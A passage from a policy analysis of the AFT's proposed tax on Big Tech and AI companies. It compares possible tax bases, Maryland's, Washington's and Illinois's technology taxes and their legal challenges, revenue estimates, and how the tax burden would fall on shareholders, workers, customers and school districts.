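| Hospital that automates its billing | Varies; many are nonprofits | Pays nothing, as it is not a technology company | Pays nothing, as it sells no AI | Pays on servers it buys | Software supplier pays, unless the hospital runs the model itself |

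The profit and loss entries for Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic come from Ramzanali's October 2026 paper. Apple has long been one of the most profitable companies in the world. Khan Academy, which makes the Khanmigo chatbot that Weingarten saw in Newark, is a nonprofit and generally owes no income tax on its educational work, even when it takes in more than it spends.

Only Microsoft, the union's partner in its training academy, clearly pays in every column. The earnings tax misses OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products are at the center of the argument about lost jobs, and reaches Apple, whose profit comes largely from phones. The token tax does the opposite. Weingarten's wording in point 10, a tax on earnings "and" some business operations, would cover both kinds of company. Later in the speech she put "or" between the possible bases, and a law that used only one of them would leave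 out at least one company she probably wanted to tax.

Weingarten aimed her proposal at Big Tech, but a receipts tax with no minimum size would also apply to a nonprofit that sells a chatbot to school districts, which would be awkward for a teachers' union.

If a hospital replaced its billing clerks with AI, its liability for the tax would depend on how it got the software. Under the bill that the AFT supports, a company selling an AI billing service would pay the tax on that service. If the hospital instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to cut its workforce costs, the hospital itself could owe the tax, according to Rep. Greg Casar's summary. The July resolution's phrase "large-scale automation systems" might cover the hospital in both cases, if its billing system counted as large-scale. Many AFT members work in hospitals, so the union has some reason to settle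 this question early.

### Why AI-driven profits are hard to separate

A tax on "AI-driven profits," as the delegates put it, would spare Apple's phone business, which is an advantage over a tax on all earnings. But companies do not keep separate accounts for AI, and much of their spending supports both AI and their other businesses.

A hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year on data centers that run both its email service and its AI products. The AI products bring in $9 billion. They use 60 percent of the computing time but 80 percent of the electricity, because AI chips need more power. If the company divides the cost by computing time, AI's share is $6 billion and its profit is $3 billion. If the company divides it by electricity, AI's share is $8 billion and its profit is $1 billion. An accountant could defend either method, and a company facing a tax on AI profits would choose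 electricity.

Revenue is no easier to divide between AI and everything else. If a company adds an AI assistant to its software and raises the subscription price from $100 to $115, AI may account for more than the extra $15. Without the assistant, some customers might have switched to a competitor, and the company would have lost their original $100 too. The problem is larger for a social media company that uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, because it sells advertising and doesn't sell AI.

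Faivre and Cen mention two remedies. Companies could report the profits attributable to AI, which would not solve the cost problem, or they could be required to put their AI activities into a separate subsidiary. A subsidiary would have its own accounts, but it would still buy computing power and sell services within the group. A company could move profit out of the taxed business without leaving the country by raising the price its cloud division charged the subsidiary.

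A Senate bill that would make AI companies pay a tax in stock shows how far a legislature might have to go to prevent this. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* explains that companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. The AI company could not own shares in a non-AI business, lend to one, or share directors or officers with one. For Microsoft, that would amount to a breakup, which seems drastic if the purpose is to calculate a tax.

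Congress could avoid having to separate AI profit from other profit by taxing whatever each company earns above its profit before the AI boom. This would be much simpler, and it would capture most of what people mean by AI fortunes. But it would also count every increase in profit as AI profit, so a company that had only sold more phones would pay too.

### What a workable legal definition would need

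A law would need a size threshold to define "Big Tech" or "major." Sen. Bernie Sanders's stock-tax bill applies to corporations and partnerships with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses. Because it counts only AI receipts, it would leave out a huge company with a small AI business and include some companies not usually considered Big Tech. The Senate staff's examples are closer to the usual meaning of the term. They would apply the deemed minimum to operators with more than $25 billion in data-center assets, and to any center where a single customer uses more than half of the services and spends at least $2 billion a year on data centers.

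A company's bill would also depend on whether the tax applied to all its AI receipts or only to those above the threshold. If a 3 percent tax applied to all AI receipts once they passed $200 million, a company with $199 million would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe about $6 million. Companies near the threshold would hold back sales or split themselves up. If the tax applied only to receipts above $200 million, the larger company would owe $30,000 and would have little reason to do either.

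The law would also need a list of taxable activities. As Leddy summarizes it, the Sanders bill covers AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. AI services include developing or selling a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the commerce secretary would adjust that amount every year. Faivre and Cen think companies can get around most such thresholds by relabeling a product or changing it slightly. It is also unclear whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer.

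They suggest relying on what companies tell their customers. If a company advertises a product as AI, the law could treat all of its data-center activity as AI activity. Companies could avoid this by dropping the label, but many depend on it to attract customers and investors. The Senate staff would exclude from the list internet infrastructure, small local data centers that do not serve the largest cloud companies, and small corporate computing departments that serve only their own workforce. A typical hospital's servers would probably fall under the last exclusion.

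Finally, the law would need rules for corporate groups. Without them, a company with $1 billion in AI receipts could split into six subsidiaries with about $167 million each, all below the $200 million threshold. The usual solution is to add up the receipts of companies under common ownership. The rules would also need to cover sales within a group, and the House bill would tax certain transactions between affiliated companies, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But ownership is not always a good test of control. A technology company can guarantee years of rent on an unbuilt data center without ever owning a share in it, so the Senate staff would also count financing and guarantees that amount to control.

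If the tax were on profit, the group rules would have to cover losses. SpaceX, for example, owns the AI developer xAI, which is unprofitable. If a group can subtract its AI losses from its other profits, owning an unprofitable AI company lowers its tax bill. Otherwise, the group has to calculate its AI profit separately, with the difficulties described above. Foreign companies in a group pose another problem, because a US business can buy AI services from data centers abroad. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff left the treatment of those data centers for further study.

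## State technology taxes that already fund education

Maryland and Washington already tax large technology companies and reserve at least part of the money for education. Maryland taxes digital advertising to pay for its public schools. Washington adds a surcharge to the business tax of its largest computing companies, mainly to pay for higher education. Neither tax is specifically on AI, but legislators in both states had to settle the thresholds, rates and definitions that the AFT's proposal lacks. Maryland has also spent years defending its tax in court, where it suffered an important loss in August 2026.

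### Maryland's digital advertising tax

The General Assembly enacted the tax in 2021 over Governor Larry Hogan's veto. According to the Maryland Tax Court's decision in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), a company owes the tax if it has at least $100 million in annual gross revenue worldwide and at least $1 million a year from digital advertising services in Maryland. The law covers banner ads, search ads and ads that appear before, between or after other content. It exempts ads on the websites and apps of broadcasters and news organizations.

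Maryland taxes a company's advertising revenue in the state at a rate that depends on its global revenue. The four rates range from 2.5 percent to 10 percent, and companies with more than $15 billion in global revenue pay the highest (Comptroller of Maryland, 2025).

Revenue from Maryland's digital ad tax goes to the Blueprint for Maryland's Future Fund, which supports a broad reform of the state's public schools, according to Conduit Street's *Digital Ad Tax Ruling Adds to Blueprint Funding Pressure* (2026). Law360's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Could Raise Up To $250M, Dept. Says* reported that, while lawmakers were considering the tax, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts forecast that it could raise up to $250 million in its first full year.

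Actual collections have been much lower, totaling about $535.5 million through July 2026 according to the tax software company Avalara (2026). Companies first paid the tax for 2022, so the average is roughly $117 million a year, a little under half of the forecast. *Wes Moore's First Budget Depends On A Tax Recently Struck Down*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly, reports collections of about $93 million for 2022 and $82.5 million for 2023. If both sources are right, revenue has since risen to about $140 million a year. These are press figures, not totals from the state's accounts.

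Maryland law directs revenue from the state's digital advertising tax to its education plan, the Blueprint for Maryland's Future. Conduit Street writes that the tax has generated hundreds of millions of dollars for the Blueprint, but Avalara reports that the state has left the money unspent because of the legal disputes over the tax. If Avalara is right, the tax has not yet funded any education.

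### Maryland's ban on itemizing the tax

Maryland's law prohibited companies from passing the tax on to customers "by means of a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item". An advertising platform could still raise its prices, but it could not list the tax separately on the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and others sued, and on August 15, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled that this ban violated the First Amendment. Judge Julius Richardson reasoned that the state had blocked companies from telling customers about the tax, according to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). A federal district court then stopped Maryland from enforcing the ban. The tax itself remained in force.

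Supporters of a tech tax may want a similar rule, since they intend the companies to pay the tax. A ban on raising prices, unlike a ban on explaining them, would regulate the price rather than the company's speech. It would also be hard to enforce, because platforms sell much of their advertising space automatically, in milliseconds, so there is no stable list price for an official to check.

### The 2026 ruling

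A Maryland trial court had already struck down the whole tax. CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland's Digital Advertising Tax* (2026) explains that the state's supreme court set that decision aside in 2023 because the companies should have gone through the state's administrative process first. Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock TV then asked the comptroller for refunds. The comptroller refused, and the companies appealed to the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency despite its name, which ruled for all three on August 14, 2026.

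Part of the ruling concerns the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars a state from discriminating against interstate business or taxing more than its fair share of it. Courts infer this doctrine from Congress's power under the US Constitution over commerce among the states. The Maryland Tax Court compared two hypothetical companies, each with $10 million of digital advertising revenue in Maryland. The first has $100 million in global revenue and owes 2.5 percent, or $250,000. The second has just over $15 billion in global revenue and owes 10 percent, or $1 million. The second company owes $750,000 more only because of its business outside Maryland.

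The Tax Court also objected to the $100 million threshold. According to testimony, at most one Maryland company met the law's thresholds, so the tax fell almost entirely on companies from elsewhere. The court found that the tax violated due process for similar reasons. CalTax reports that in Peacock's case, the court also held that the exemption for certain broadcasters and news organizations violated the First Amendment.

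A state that adopted the AFT's proposal could face the same problem, since it would need a high size threshold to limit the tax to Big Tech. Few states besides California and Washington are home to companies of that size. A state could reduce the risk by charging a single rate and counting only in-state revenue toward the threshold, but it would then also tax some fairly small companies.

Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026), and the case appears to be still pending. Avalara expected that an appeal could pause the refunds. The Apple order covers only the tax for 2022, so the state could owe much more if it loses and other companies claim refunds for other years. Legislators seem to have planned for that possibility, since a state budget act directs the comptroller to set an interest rate for such refunds, according to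 Withum's *Maryland State Tax Updates*.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The other part of the ruling rests on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that bars states and local governments from imposing "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the state does not generally impose it on similar goods or services sold offline.

Maryland has no statewide tax on billboards, newspaper ads, direct mail or broadcast commercials, and the state's own expert agreed that digital advertising is electronic commerce. The dispute was over whether digital and traditional advertising are "similar", a word the Act does not define. The state argued that digital advertising is a different business because software places each ad automatically, using data about the person who will see it. Under questioning, its expert would not agree that a taxi with a driver is similar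 to a driverless one. The Tax Court judged the two kinds of advertising to be similar because the purpose of all advertising is to get people to buy something or take some other action.

The Tax Court acknowledged that this "may be a close question in the abstract", and other courts have reached different answers. In 2013, the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a tax rule for certain online ads because the state had no such rule for print or broadcast ads. In 2019, an Illinois appeals court let Chicago tax streaming services because the city already taxed other amusements.

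A 2023 Arizona decision is the most relevant to AI. The payroll company ADP once processed its customers' payrolls by hand, which Arizona did not tax. It later rented them software that did most of the work, and the state taxed that. The Arizona court allowed the tax because the difference between the two services came from automation, not the internet. The Maryland Tax Court thought the case had little to do with advertising, but it could matter a lot for the tech tax. If a state taxed an AI tutor that pupils use online but not human tutors, it could use the Arizona court's reasoning to argue that automation had changed the service. But the tax would probably be illegal under the Maryland test, because both tutors have the same purpose.

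The risk also depends on what a state taxes. A tax on servers or on the electricity that data centers use should be easier to defend than a tax on AI subscriptions, because it would fall on physical things rather than online sales. Ramzanali catalogs 34 taxes and indicates which levels of government could adopt each one, but cautions that some of these powers are contested.

None of this prevents Congress from enacting a federal tech tax. The Act defines a discriminatory tax as one "imposed by a State or political subdivision thereof", which doesn't include a federal tax. Even if the definition were broader, Congress could amend it by ordinary statute. Congress could also add an exception to the Act for state taxes on AI. The dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states, so a federal tax could have rates that rise with a company's global revenue.

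The First Amendment does apply to Congress, so a federal tech tax with a ban on itemizing it, or with an exemption like Maryland's for news organizations, could face the same free-speech objections.

### Washington's surcharge on computing companies

Washington taxes a narrower group of companies at a simpler rate. Since April 2020 the state has charged a "workforce education investment surcharge" on what the law calls select advanced computing businesses. A Washington State Legislature bill analysis describes these as companies with worldwide gross revenue above $25 billion that design software or hardware, provide cloud computing, or run an online marketplace, search engine or social network. The Washington Research Council's *Who pays the advanced computing surcharge?* lists exceptions for mobile and wired telecommunications, financial institutions, hospitals and health care clinics. The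 hospital exception would suit the AFT, which has members who work in hospitals.

The surcharge is added to Washington's business and occupation tax, a general gross receipts tax on businesses. It applies to income that the state classifies under services and other activities. The Washington Department of Revenue's *Select advanced computing businesses* gives the current rate as 7.5 percent, on top of the ordinary 1.5 percent, with a maximum surcharge of $75 million a year. Until the end of 2025, the rate was 1.22 percent and the maximum was $9 million. The maximum applies to a group of affiliated companies as a whole.

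A company now reaches the cap at $1 billion of taxable service income and owes no surcharge on anything beyond that. With $10 billion, it would pay an effective rate of 0.75 percent, a tenth of the official rate. The cap makes the cost predictable for the companies, but the state gets nothing extra from the largest of them as they grow, which is the opposite of Maryland's design.

Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, says the state originally expected only about four companies to pay. If four companies paid the maximum, the surcharge would raise $300 million a year under the new cap, compared with $36 million under the old one. Actual revenue could be lower if some do not reach the cap, or higher if more companies qualify. GeekWire reported that the bill that increased the surcharge was projected to raise more than $2 billion over two years, but that figure includes increases in other business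 taxes.

Revenue from the original surcharge went into the state's Workforce Education Investment Account, which helps fund college grants. In 2025 some legislators wanted to remove the $9 million cap. The Washington State Legislature's *HB 1839* proposed using additional money to extend the grants to more families, train more teachers and add places at colleges. The legislature raised the cap instead. It also tied the money less closely to colleges by stating its intent to put revenue from the 2025 tax package into the general fund, with a portion for the education account. The purposes it named included public schools, health care and social services.

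The companies' reaction has been mixed. According to the Lewiston Tribune (2025), Microsoft was a key supporter of the act that set up the education funding but had no comment on removing the cap. A representative of TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Meta, testified at the hearing. Microsoft's early support shows that a large technology company can accept a tax for education, at least when the money trains people it might hire. But the original cap kept the tax small. A company with $25 billion in revenue would pay at most $9 million, or less than 0.04 percent of revenue, and even the new cap is only 0.3 percent.

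The 2025 law exempts companies that pay the computing surcharge from a new surcharge on other businesses with more than $250 million in annual taxable income, according to GeekWire.

The legal position of Washington's computing surcharge looks stronger than that of Maryland's tax, though both use worldwide revenue to decide who pays. In 2021 Washington's supreme court upheld a similar surcharge of 1.2 percent on banks with at least $1 billion in global profit. The Maryland Tax Court distinguished that case partly because the bank surcharge had a single rate and was added to a tax that all financial institutions already paid. Both points are also true of the computing surcharge. However, nobody in the bank case argued that the tax was unfairly apportioned, so the decision leaves that question open. Microsoft and Amazon are also based in Washington, which makes it harder to describe the surcharge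 as a tax on outsiders.

### The Illinois social media fee and other proposals

In February 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker proposed a monthly fee on social media companies that would raise about $200 million a year for education. Larger companies would pay more per user, and Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026) reported that the plan would bar them from passing the cost on to users.

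The legislature included a version of the fee in its budget legislation, and Pritzker signed it on June 16. The fee starts on January 1, 2027, and applies to platforms that collect data from more than 100,000 Illinois users, according to PwC's *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes* (2026). The smallest of these platforms will pay 10 cents per user each month, while those with at least a million users will pay $165,000 plus 50 cents per user, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass Gov. JB Pritzker's $56 billion 2026 budget*. At 50 cents a month, or $6 a year, raising $200 million would take about 33 million accounts. Illinois has nearly 13 million residents, so the average resident would need accounts on two or three large platforms, which seems plausible.

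The link to schools later became less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Governor Approves Taxes on Digital Ads, Social Media* (2026) described the package as raising more than $800 million to support the state's $55.9 billion budget. That description does not rule out an earmark for education, but the governor's stated purpose in February was not itself one.

The same law creates a 10 percent tax on targeted advertising, meaning ads chosen using personal information about the viewer. It applies to companies with more than $1 million in receipts from such ads in Illinois. All of these companies face the same rate, whereas Maryland's tax made the rate depend on a company's business elsewhere. The Internet Tax Freedom Act remains a problem because the law taxes only ads on digital interfaces, particularly since the Illinois Supreme Court has already struck down an online advertising rule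 under that act.

Both Illinois taxes could end up in court. The state enacted them over the objections of technology companies, which warned of constitutional challenges, and CBS News reports that a similar social media tax in Chicago is already in court. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026) includes a report that tax officials in Illinois, Utah and Washington were studying the Maryland ruling because of their own new advertising taxes. Apple had also argued that several states might tax the same ad, which the Maryland Tax Court dismissed as only a risk. The spread of these taxes could therefore strengthen the companies' case.

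Maryland legislators have also considered a 6 percent tax on data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy group that criticized the plan, estimated that the tax could raise $90 million to $100 million a year. Part of the money would have gone to the Blueprint fund, and some to privacy protection, digital literacy and AI projects.

### How the tech tax compares

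None of the three states names the companies that must pay. Each defines them by size and activity.

| | Maryland advertising tax | Washington computing surcharge | Illinois social media fee | AFT tech tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies with at least $100 million in global revenue and $1 million in Maryland digital advertising revenue | Computing companies with more than $25 billion in global revenue | Platforms that collect data from more than 100,000 Illinois users | Big Tech in May; a wider group in July, also undefined |
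| Base | Digital advertising revenue in Maryland | Service income taxable in Washington | Number of users in Illinois | Undecided; earnings, some business operations, hardware or data processing |
| Earmark | Public school reform fund | Workforce education account; since 2025 also the general fund | Education in the governor's proposal; unclear in the final law | None in May; eight suggested uses in July |
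| Legal risk | High; the Tax Court ruled against it and the state has appealed | Moderate; a similar surcharge on banks survived a challenge | High; a similar Chicago tax is in court | Lower for a federal tax; for a state tax, depends on the base and threshold |

Washington's definition is probably the most useful for the AFT. It would cover the six companies usually called Big Tech. It would also cover OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their losses, if their annual revenue was above $25 billion. It would exclude most employers that only use AI, which the July resolution might include.

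Maryland's tax is the most clearly earmarked for public schools, but its revenue is the least reliable. If a state adopted the tech tax and companies sued, the state could hold the money until the courts ruled, as Maryland reportedly has, or spend it and risk having to pay refunds from elsewhere in its budget. Either way, a school district could not safely use the money to hire permanent teachers.

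## How much the tax could raise and who would bear it

The AFT has not published an estimate of how much the tech tax would raise. Weingarten gave no figure in May, and the union asked only for a "substantial" tax in its July resolution. Any revenue figure is therefore illustrative, and the union has not proposed the 1 and 3 percent rates used as examples below.

### A tax on earnings

The calculation itself is short:

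revenue = rate × tax base × (1 − share of the base lost)

The last term allows for avoidance, such as moving profit abroad.

Four of the companies usually called Big Tech each made more than $60 billion in profit in a recent financial year. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the year to September 2026, and Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) gives its net income, or profit after tax, as $132.2 billion. Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $133.7 billion for the year to June 2026, and Alphabet (2026) reported $132.2 billion for 2025. Meta's net income was $60.5 billion in 2025.

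Together the four companies earned $458.6 billion. A 1 percent tax on those earnings would raise $4.6 billion a year, and a 3 percent tax would raise $13.8 billion. If the tax base shrank by a tenth, those amounts would fall to $4.1 billion and $12.4 billion. Including Amazon and Nvidia would increase the totals considerably, by $1 billion for every $100 billion of their profit under a 1 percent tax.

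The loss of a tenth is a guess, and some lawmakers would expect more. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus: "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." A 3 percent tax on profit probably would not drive much AI development out of the country, since the company would keep the other 97 percent. Companies can move profit on paper more easily than they can move engineers and data centers, so profit shifting is the more likely source of losses.

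Higher rates would give companies more reason to avoid the tax. If the loss grew in proportion to the rate, a 6 percent tax would lose a fifth of the base, compared with a tenth for a 3 percent tax. It would then raise $22.0 billion, which is 78 percent more than the 3 percent tax would raise, even though the rate is twice as high.

### A tax on revenue

A gross receipts tax at the same rate would raise about three times as much, because these companies' revenue is about three times their profit. Meta's revenue, for example, was $201 billion in 2025. The table also includes two AI developers that reported losses. Anthropic's figures cover only the first half of 2026.

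| Company and period | Net profit or loss | 3% of profit | Revenue | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, year to September 2026 | $132.2 billion | $4.0 billion | $478.8 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $133.7 billion | $4.0 billion | $331.8 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $132.2 billion | $4.0 billion | $402.8 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | $60.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $201.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
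| Total for these four (rounded) | $458.6 billion | $13.8 billion | $1,414 billion | $42.4 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Loss of $60.4 billion | Nothing | $13.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Loss of $80.7 billion | Nothing | $16.3 billion | $0.5 billion |

A gross receipts tax of about 1 percent would therefore raise as much from the four companies as a 3 percent tax on their profit, though it would divide the burden differently among them. Apple and Microsoft would owe nearly the same under the profit tax, but Apple would owe 44 percent more than Microsoft under the gross receipts tax because a smaller share of its revenue is profit.

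The $42.4 billion figure is too high for a realistic tax because it counts worldwide sales. A gross receipts tax would normally cover only sales in the United States, which made up 48 percent of Alphabet's revenue. If the other three companies had the same share, the tax would raise $20.5 billion, or $18.4 billion if the base shrank by a tenth. Official estimators would then subtract roughly a quarter of that. They reason that money a company pays in such a tax is no longer available for wages and profits, so the government collects less in income and payroll taxes. That leaves about $13.8 billion, a third of the starting figure.

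Gross receipts taxes can also fall on the same computing twice. The newsletter capefearadvisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. If those payments were about $16 billion and all counted as taxable receipts, Microsoft would owe about $480 million on them. OpenAI would owe another $392 million on its own sales, and Microsoft might raise its prices to recover its share of the tax.

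### The measure of profit

Net income is convenient because companies publish it, but Congress could choose a different measure. Income tax normally applies to profit before tax. Alphabet's was $158.8 billion in 2025, so a 3 percent tax on it would come to $4.8 billion, compared with $4.0 billion on net income.

Published profit also includes gains and losses on investments in other companies. Microsoft recorded about $5.0 billion of net gains from its investment in OpenAI last fiscal year, but the investment reduced its profit by $3.6 billion the year before. A tax on published profit would thus collect some money when OpenAI's value rose, even though OpenAI itself owed nothing, and less when it fell.

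Taxable income can be much lower than either figure. *Amazon, Meta, and Alphabet Report Plunging Tax Bills* (2026), a notice from the left-leaning tax research group ITEP, attributes the companies' lower tax bills to data-center construction and the 2025 tax law. Alphabet's accounts fit this explanation. Its pretax profit rose by a third in 2025, but its income tax charge, excluding tax deferred to other years, fell from about $25.0 billion to $18.3 billion.

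Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment that year and deducted $21.1 billion of depreciation in calculating its profit. If it could deduct all the spending at once instead of the depreciation, its $158.8 billion profit would fall to about $88.5 billion, and a 3 percent tax would raise $2.7 billion. The company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Deducting that much at once from the previous year's profit would leave almost nothing to tax. The real effect would be smaller, since buildings and equipment abroad generally do not qualify for immediate deduction and Alphabet's profit may have grown. The choice of deductions could still affect revenue more than the choice between a 1 percent and a 3 percent rate.

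### What a loss-making AI developer would owe

Anthropic would owe nothing under a tax on net income because it reported a loss of $80.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge for notes that investors can convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Anthropic did not spend that money, and a tax law would not necessarily let the company deduct it.

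Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million. The company also publishes an adjusted figure that excludes stock-based pay and noncash donations to charity. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion and notes that this is not a profit under standard accounting rules. A 3 percent tax on that adjusted profit would be $49 million. A 3 percent gross receipts tax would be $489 million, which would increase the operating loss to about $1.2 billion.

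An earnings tax might soon apply to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, already calls the company profitable and cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. But US tax law lets a company use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a year. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, including a $34 billion accounting charge. If the other $8 billion counted as a tax loss and the company later made $10 billion in a year, it could deduct the $8 billion and owe $60 million at a 3 percent rate, instead of $300 million. Congress could disallow past losses, but companies would object that it was taxing them before they had recovered their costs.

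OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, so its $392 million gross receipts tax would have added about 2 percent to that loss. The company would still have had to raise prices, cut costs or ask investors for more money to pay the tax.

### Comparison with school budgets

At a 3 percent rate, the tax on the four companies' earnings would raise $12.4 billion, assuming the tax base shrinks by a tenth. Even if public schools received all of it, that would add only 1.2 percent to their fiscal 2024 revenue.

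The $12.4 billion would come to about $250 for each of the roughly 49 million public school pupils in the United States. That is 2.3 percent of what Idaho spends per pupil and 0.8 percent of what New York spends. At that rate, a school with 500 pupils would get about $125,000, roughly the cost of employing one more teacher, including benefits.

If schools got an equal eighth of the money under the July resolution, they would receive $1.5 billion, or about $32 per pupil, and the 500-pupil school would receive about $16,000. The tax would have to raise about $80 billion for an eighth of it to increase school revenue by one percent. To raise that much, Congress would have to tax these four companies' earnings at about 19 percent, on top of the existing corporate income tax, assuming the companies still avoided only a tenth of the new tax.

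The tax looks much larger when compared with federal education programs. Congress gave the Title I program for poorer schools about $18.4 billion for fiscal 2025. The $12.4 billion would increase that by two-thirds if Congress did not cut the ordinary appropriation. Weingarten said in May that a federal tax credit for private schooling could cost more than $50 billion a year, double what the federal government spends on poor pupils and those with disabilities. That implies about $25 billion for the two groups, but Title I and the main special education grants total about $33 billion. The tax would equal a little over a third of that total.

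Even after losing a tenth of its base, the 1 percent tax would take less than a month to raise the $289 million in education research money that Weingarten said the administration had withheld. A very small tax would therefore be enough to replace the research money, but only a very large one would make much difference to ordinary school budgets.

### Shareholders, workers and customers

The closest existing tax to one on earnings is the corporate income tax. Three official US budget bodies divide its burden between owners of capital and workers, and assign no share to customers. The Congressional Budget Office assigns 75 percent to owners and 25 percent to workers. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the revenue from tax bills for Congress, uses the same split in the long run but assigns the whole burden to owners at first. The Treasury has assigned 82 percent to owners and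 18 percent to workers.

Under the Congressional Budget Office's split, owners would bear $9.3 billion of a $12.4 billion tax, and workers throughout the economy, not just at Apple or Microsoft, would bear $3.1 billion. In theory, a tax on profit discourages investment, which leaves workers with less equipment, makes them less productive and eventually lowers their pay. The workers' share may be smaller for a tax on only the largest technology companies, because some of these companies' profit comes from market power, such as Google's in search. Taxing that part of their profit gives them less reason to cut investment.

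Not all owners of capital are rich. Teachers' pension funds, for example, hold shares in the big technology companies. If a fund owned $10 billion of those shares and a permanent tax reduced the companies' after-tax profit by 3 percent, the fund's shares would lose about $300 million in value, other things being equal. School districts and states might eventually have to contribute more to make up the difference.

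Customers are more likely to bear part of a gross receipts tax than part of a tax on profit. A company already charging its most profitable price has little reason to raise it in response to a profit tax, because the same price also gives it the largest after-tax profit. A tax on revenue can give it a reason to raise prices because it cannot deduct its costs.

Suppose an AI service sells for $100 a month and the computing behind it costs the company $40 per customer. A 3 percent gross receipts tax takes $3 of the price and leaves the $40 cost unchanged. The company would set the same price as if there were no tax and its cost had risen to $41.24. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the most profitable price becomes about $100.62, so customers bear about a fifth of the tax. If serving another customer cost nothing, as is nearly true of ordinary software, the tax would not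 change the most profitable price.

AI costs more to supply than ordinary software. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55 percent of its revenue, though part of that went to developing models, a cost that does not depend on the number of customers. Who bears the tax also depends on competition. If rivals had already forced prices down to cost, companies would have to pass on nearly all of the tax or lose money on every sale.

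### Digital services taxes abroad

Several countries tax large technology companies' revenue from local users, and some of the companies have openly charged their customers for it. Britain introduced a 2 percent digital services tax in April 2020 on search engines, social media and online marketplaces. That November, Google began adding 2 percent to bills for ads shown in Britain. It added 5 percent in Austria, which taxes digital advertising at that rate. It later added 2 percent in France and Spain, where the tax is 3 percent.

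Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent in September 2020. A 15 percent fee on a £100 item rose from £15 to £15.30. The seller could either earn 30 pence less or charge the shopper 30 pence more.

These surcharges are good evidence that companies will try to pass on a tax on revenue, but they do not show who ultimately bears it. Google sells most of its ads by auction. An advertiser willing to spend £100 in total can respond to a 2 percent surcharge by bidding about £98, and if every advertiser does so, Google bears the tax despite the surcharge. Amazon's sellers pay a fixed fee, so they cannot offset a surcharge by bidding less. A school district buying software at a list price is more like an Amazon seller than a Google advertiser.

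### A school district's software contract

A hypothetical district with 20,000 pupils pays a large technology company $1 million a year for software with an AI assistant. Under a 3 percent gross receipts tax, the company owes $30,000 on the contract. To keep $1 million after tax, it would have to charge $1,030,928, because the increase is also taxed. The district would pay about $31,000 more, or $1.55 per pupil. If the company passed on only half of the increase, the district would pay about $15,000 more.

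School districts generally do not pay sales tax, but that exemption would not shield them from a price increase here, because the vendor legally owes the tax. A fixed-price contract would protect a district until renewal, unless its terms let the vendor add new taxes to the price. A large district could perhaps negotiate the increase away, but a small one that had already trained its teachers on the software would have less bargaining power.

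Whether the district gained or lost money would depend mainly on how the revenue was used. Under the May plan, which directs no money to schools, the district could pay $31,000 more for software and receive nothing. A 3 percent tax on the four companies' US sales could raise $18.4 billion before the estimators' final adjustment. Under the July resolution, schools might get an eighth of that, which would bring the district about $940,000 if it were divided equally among pupils. Even if the state cut its own funding to the district by half that amount, the district would gain about $440,000 after paying the higher software price.

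## The argument for the tax and the objections to it

Weingarten never set out her case for the tech tax step by step, and she left part of it unsaid. Reconstructed from the May speech, it has five premises:

1. AI imposes costs on workers, households and the environment.
2. The companies that profit from AI should pay those costs.
3. They can afford to.
4. The taxes they already owe do not make them pay.
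5. A special tax is the right remedy.

She needs all five. She did not state the fourth outright, but a tax to make companies pay their "fair share" is necessary only if they do not pay it now. In July the delegates added another premise:

6. Public money and publicly educated workers helped create the profits, so the public deserves part of them.

Premise 6 can replace premises 1 and 2, because it gives the public a claim on the profits even if AI harms nobody. The argument would still need premises 3, 4 and 5.

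### The source of the 16,000 figure

The only figure Weingarten gave for the harm was the 16,000 workers "estimated to lose their jobs each month". She did not say whose estimate it was, but it matches one by Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had reported Peng's estimate in Fortune seven weeks before the speech.

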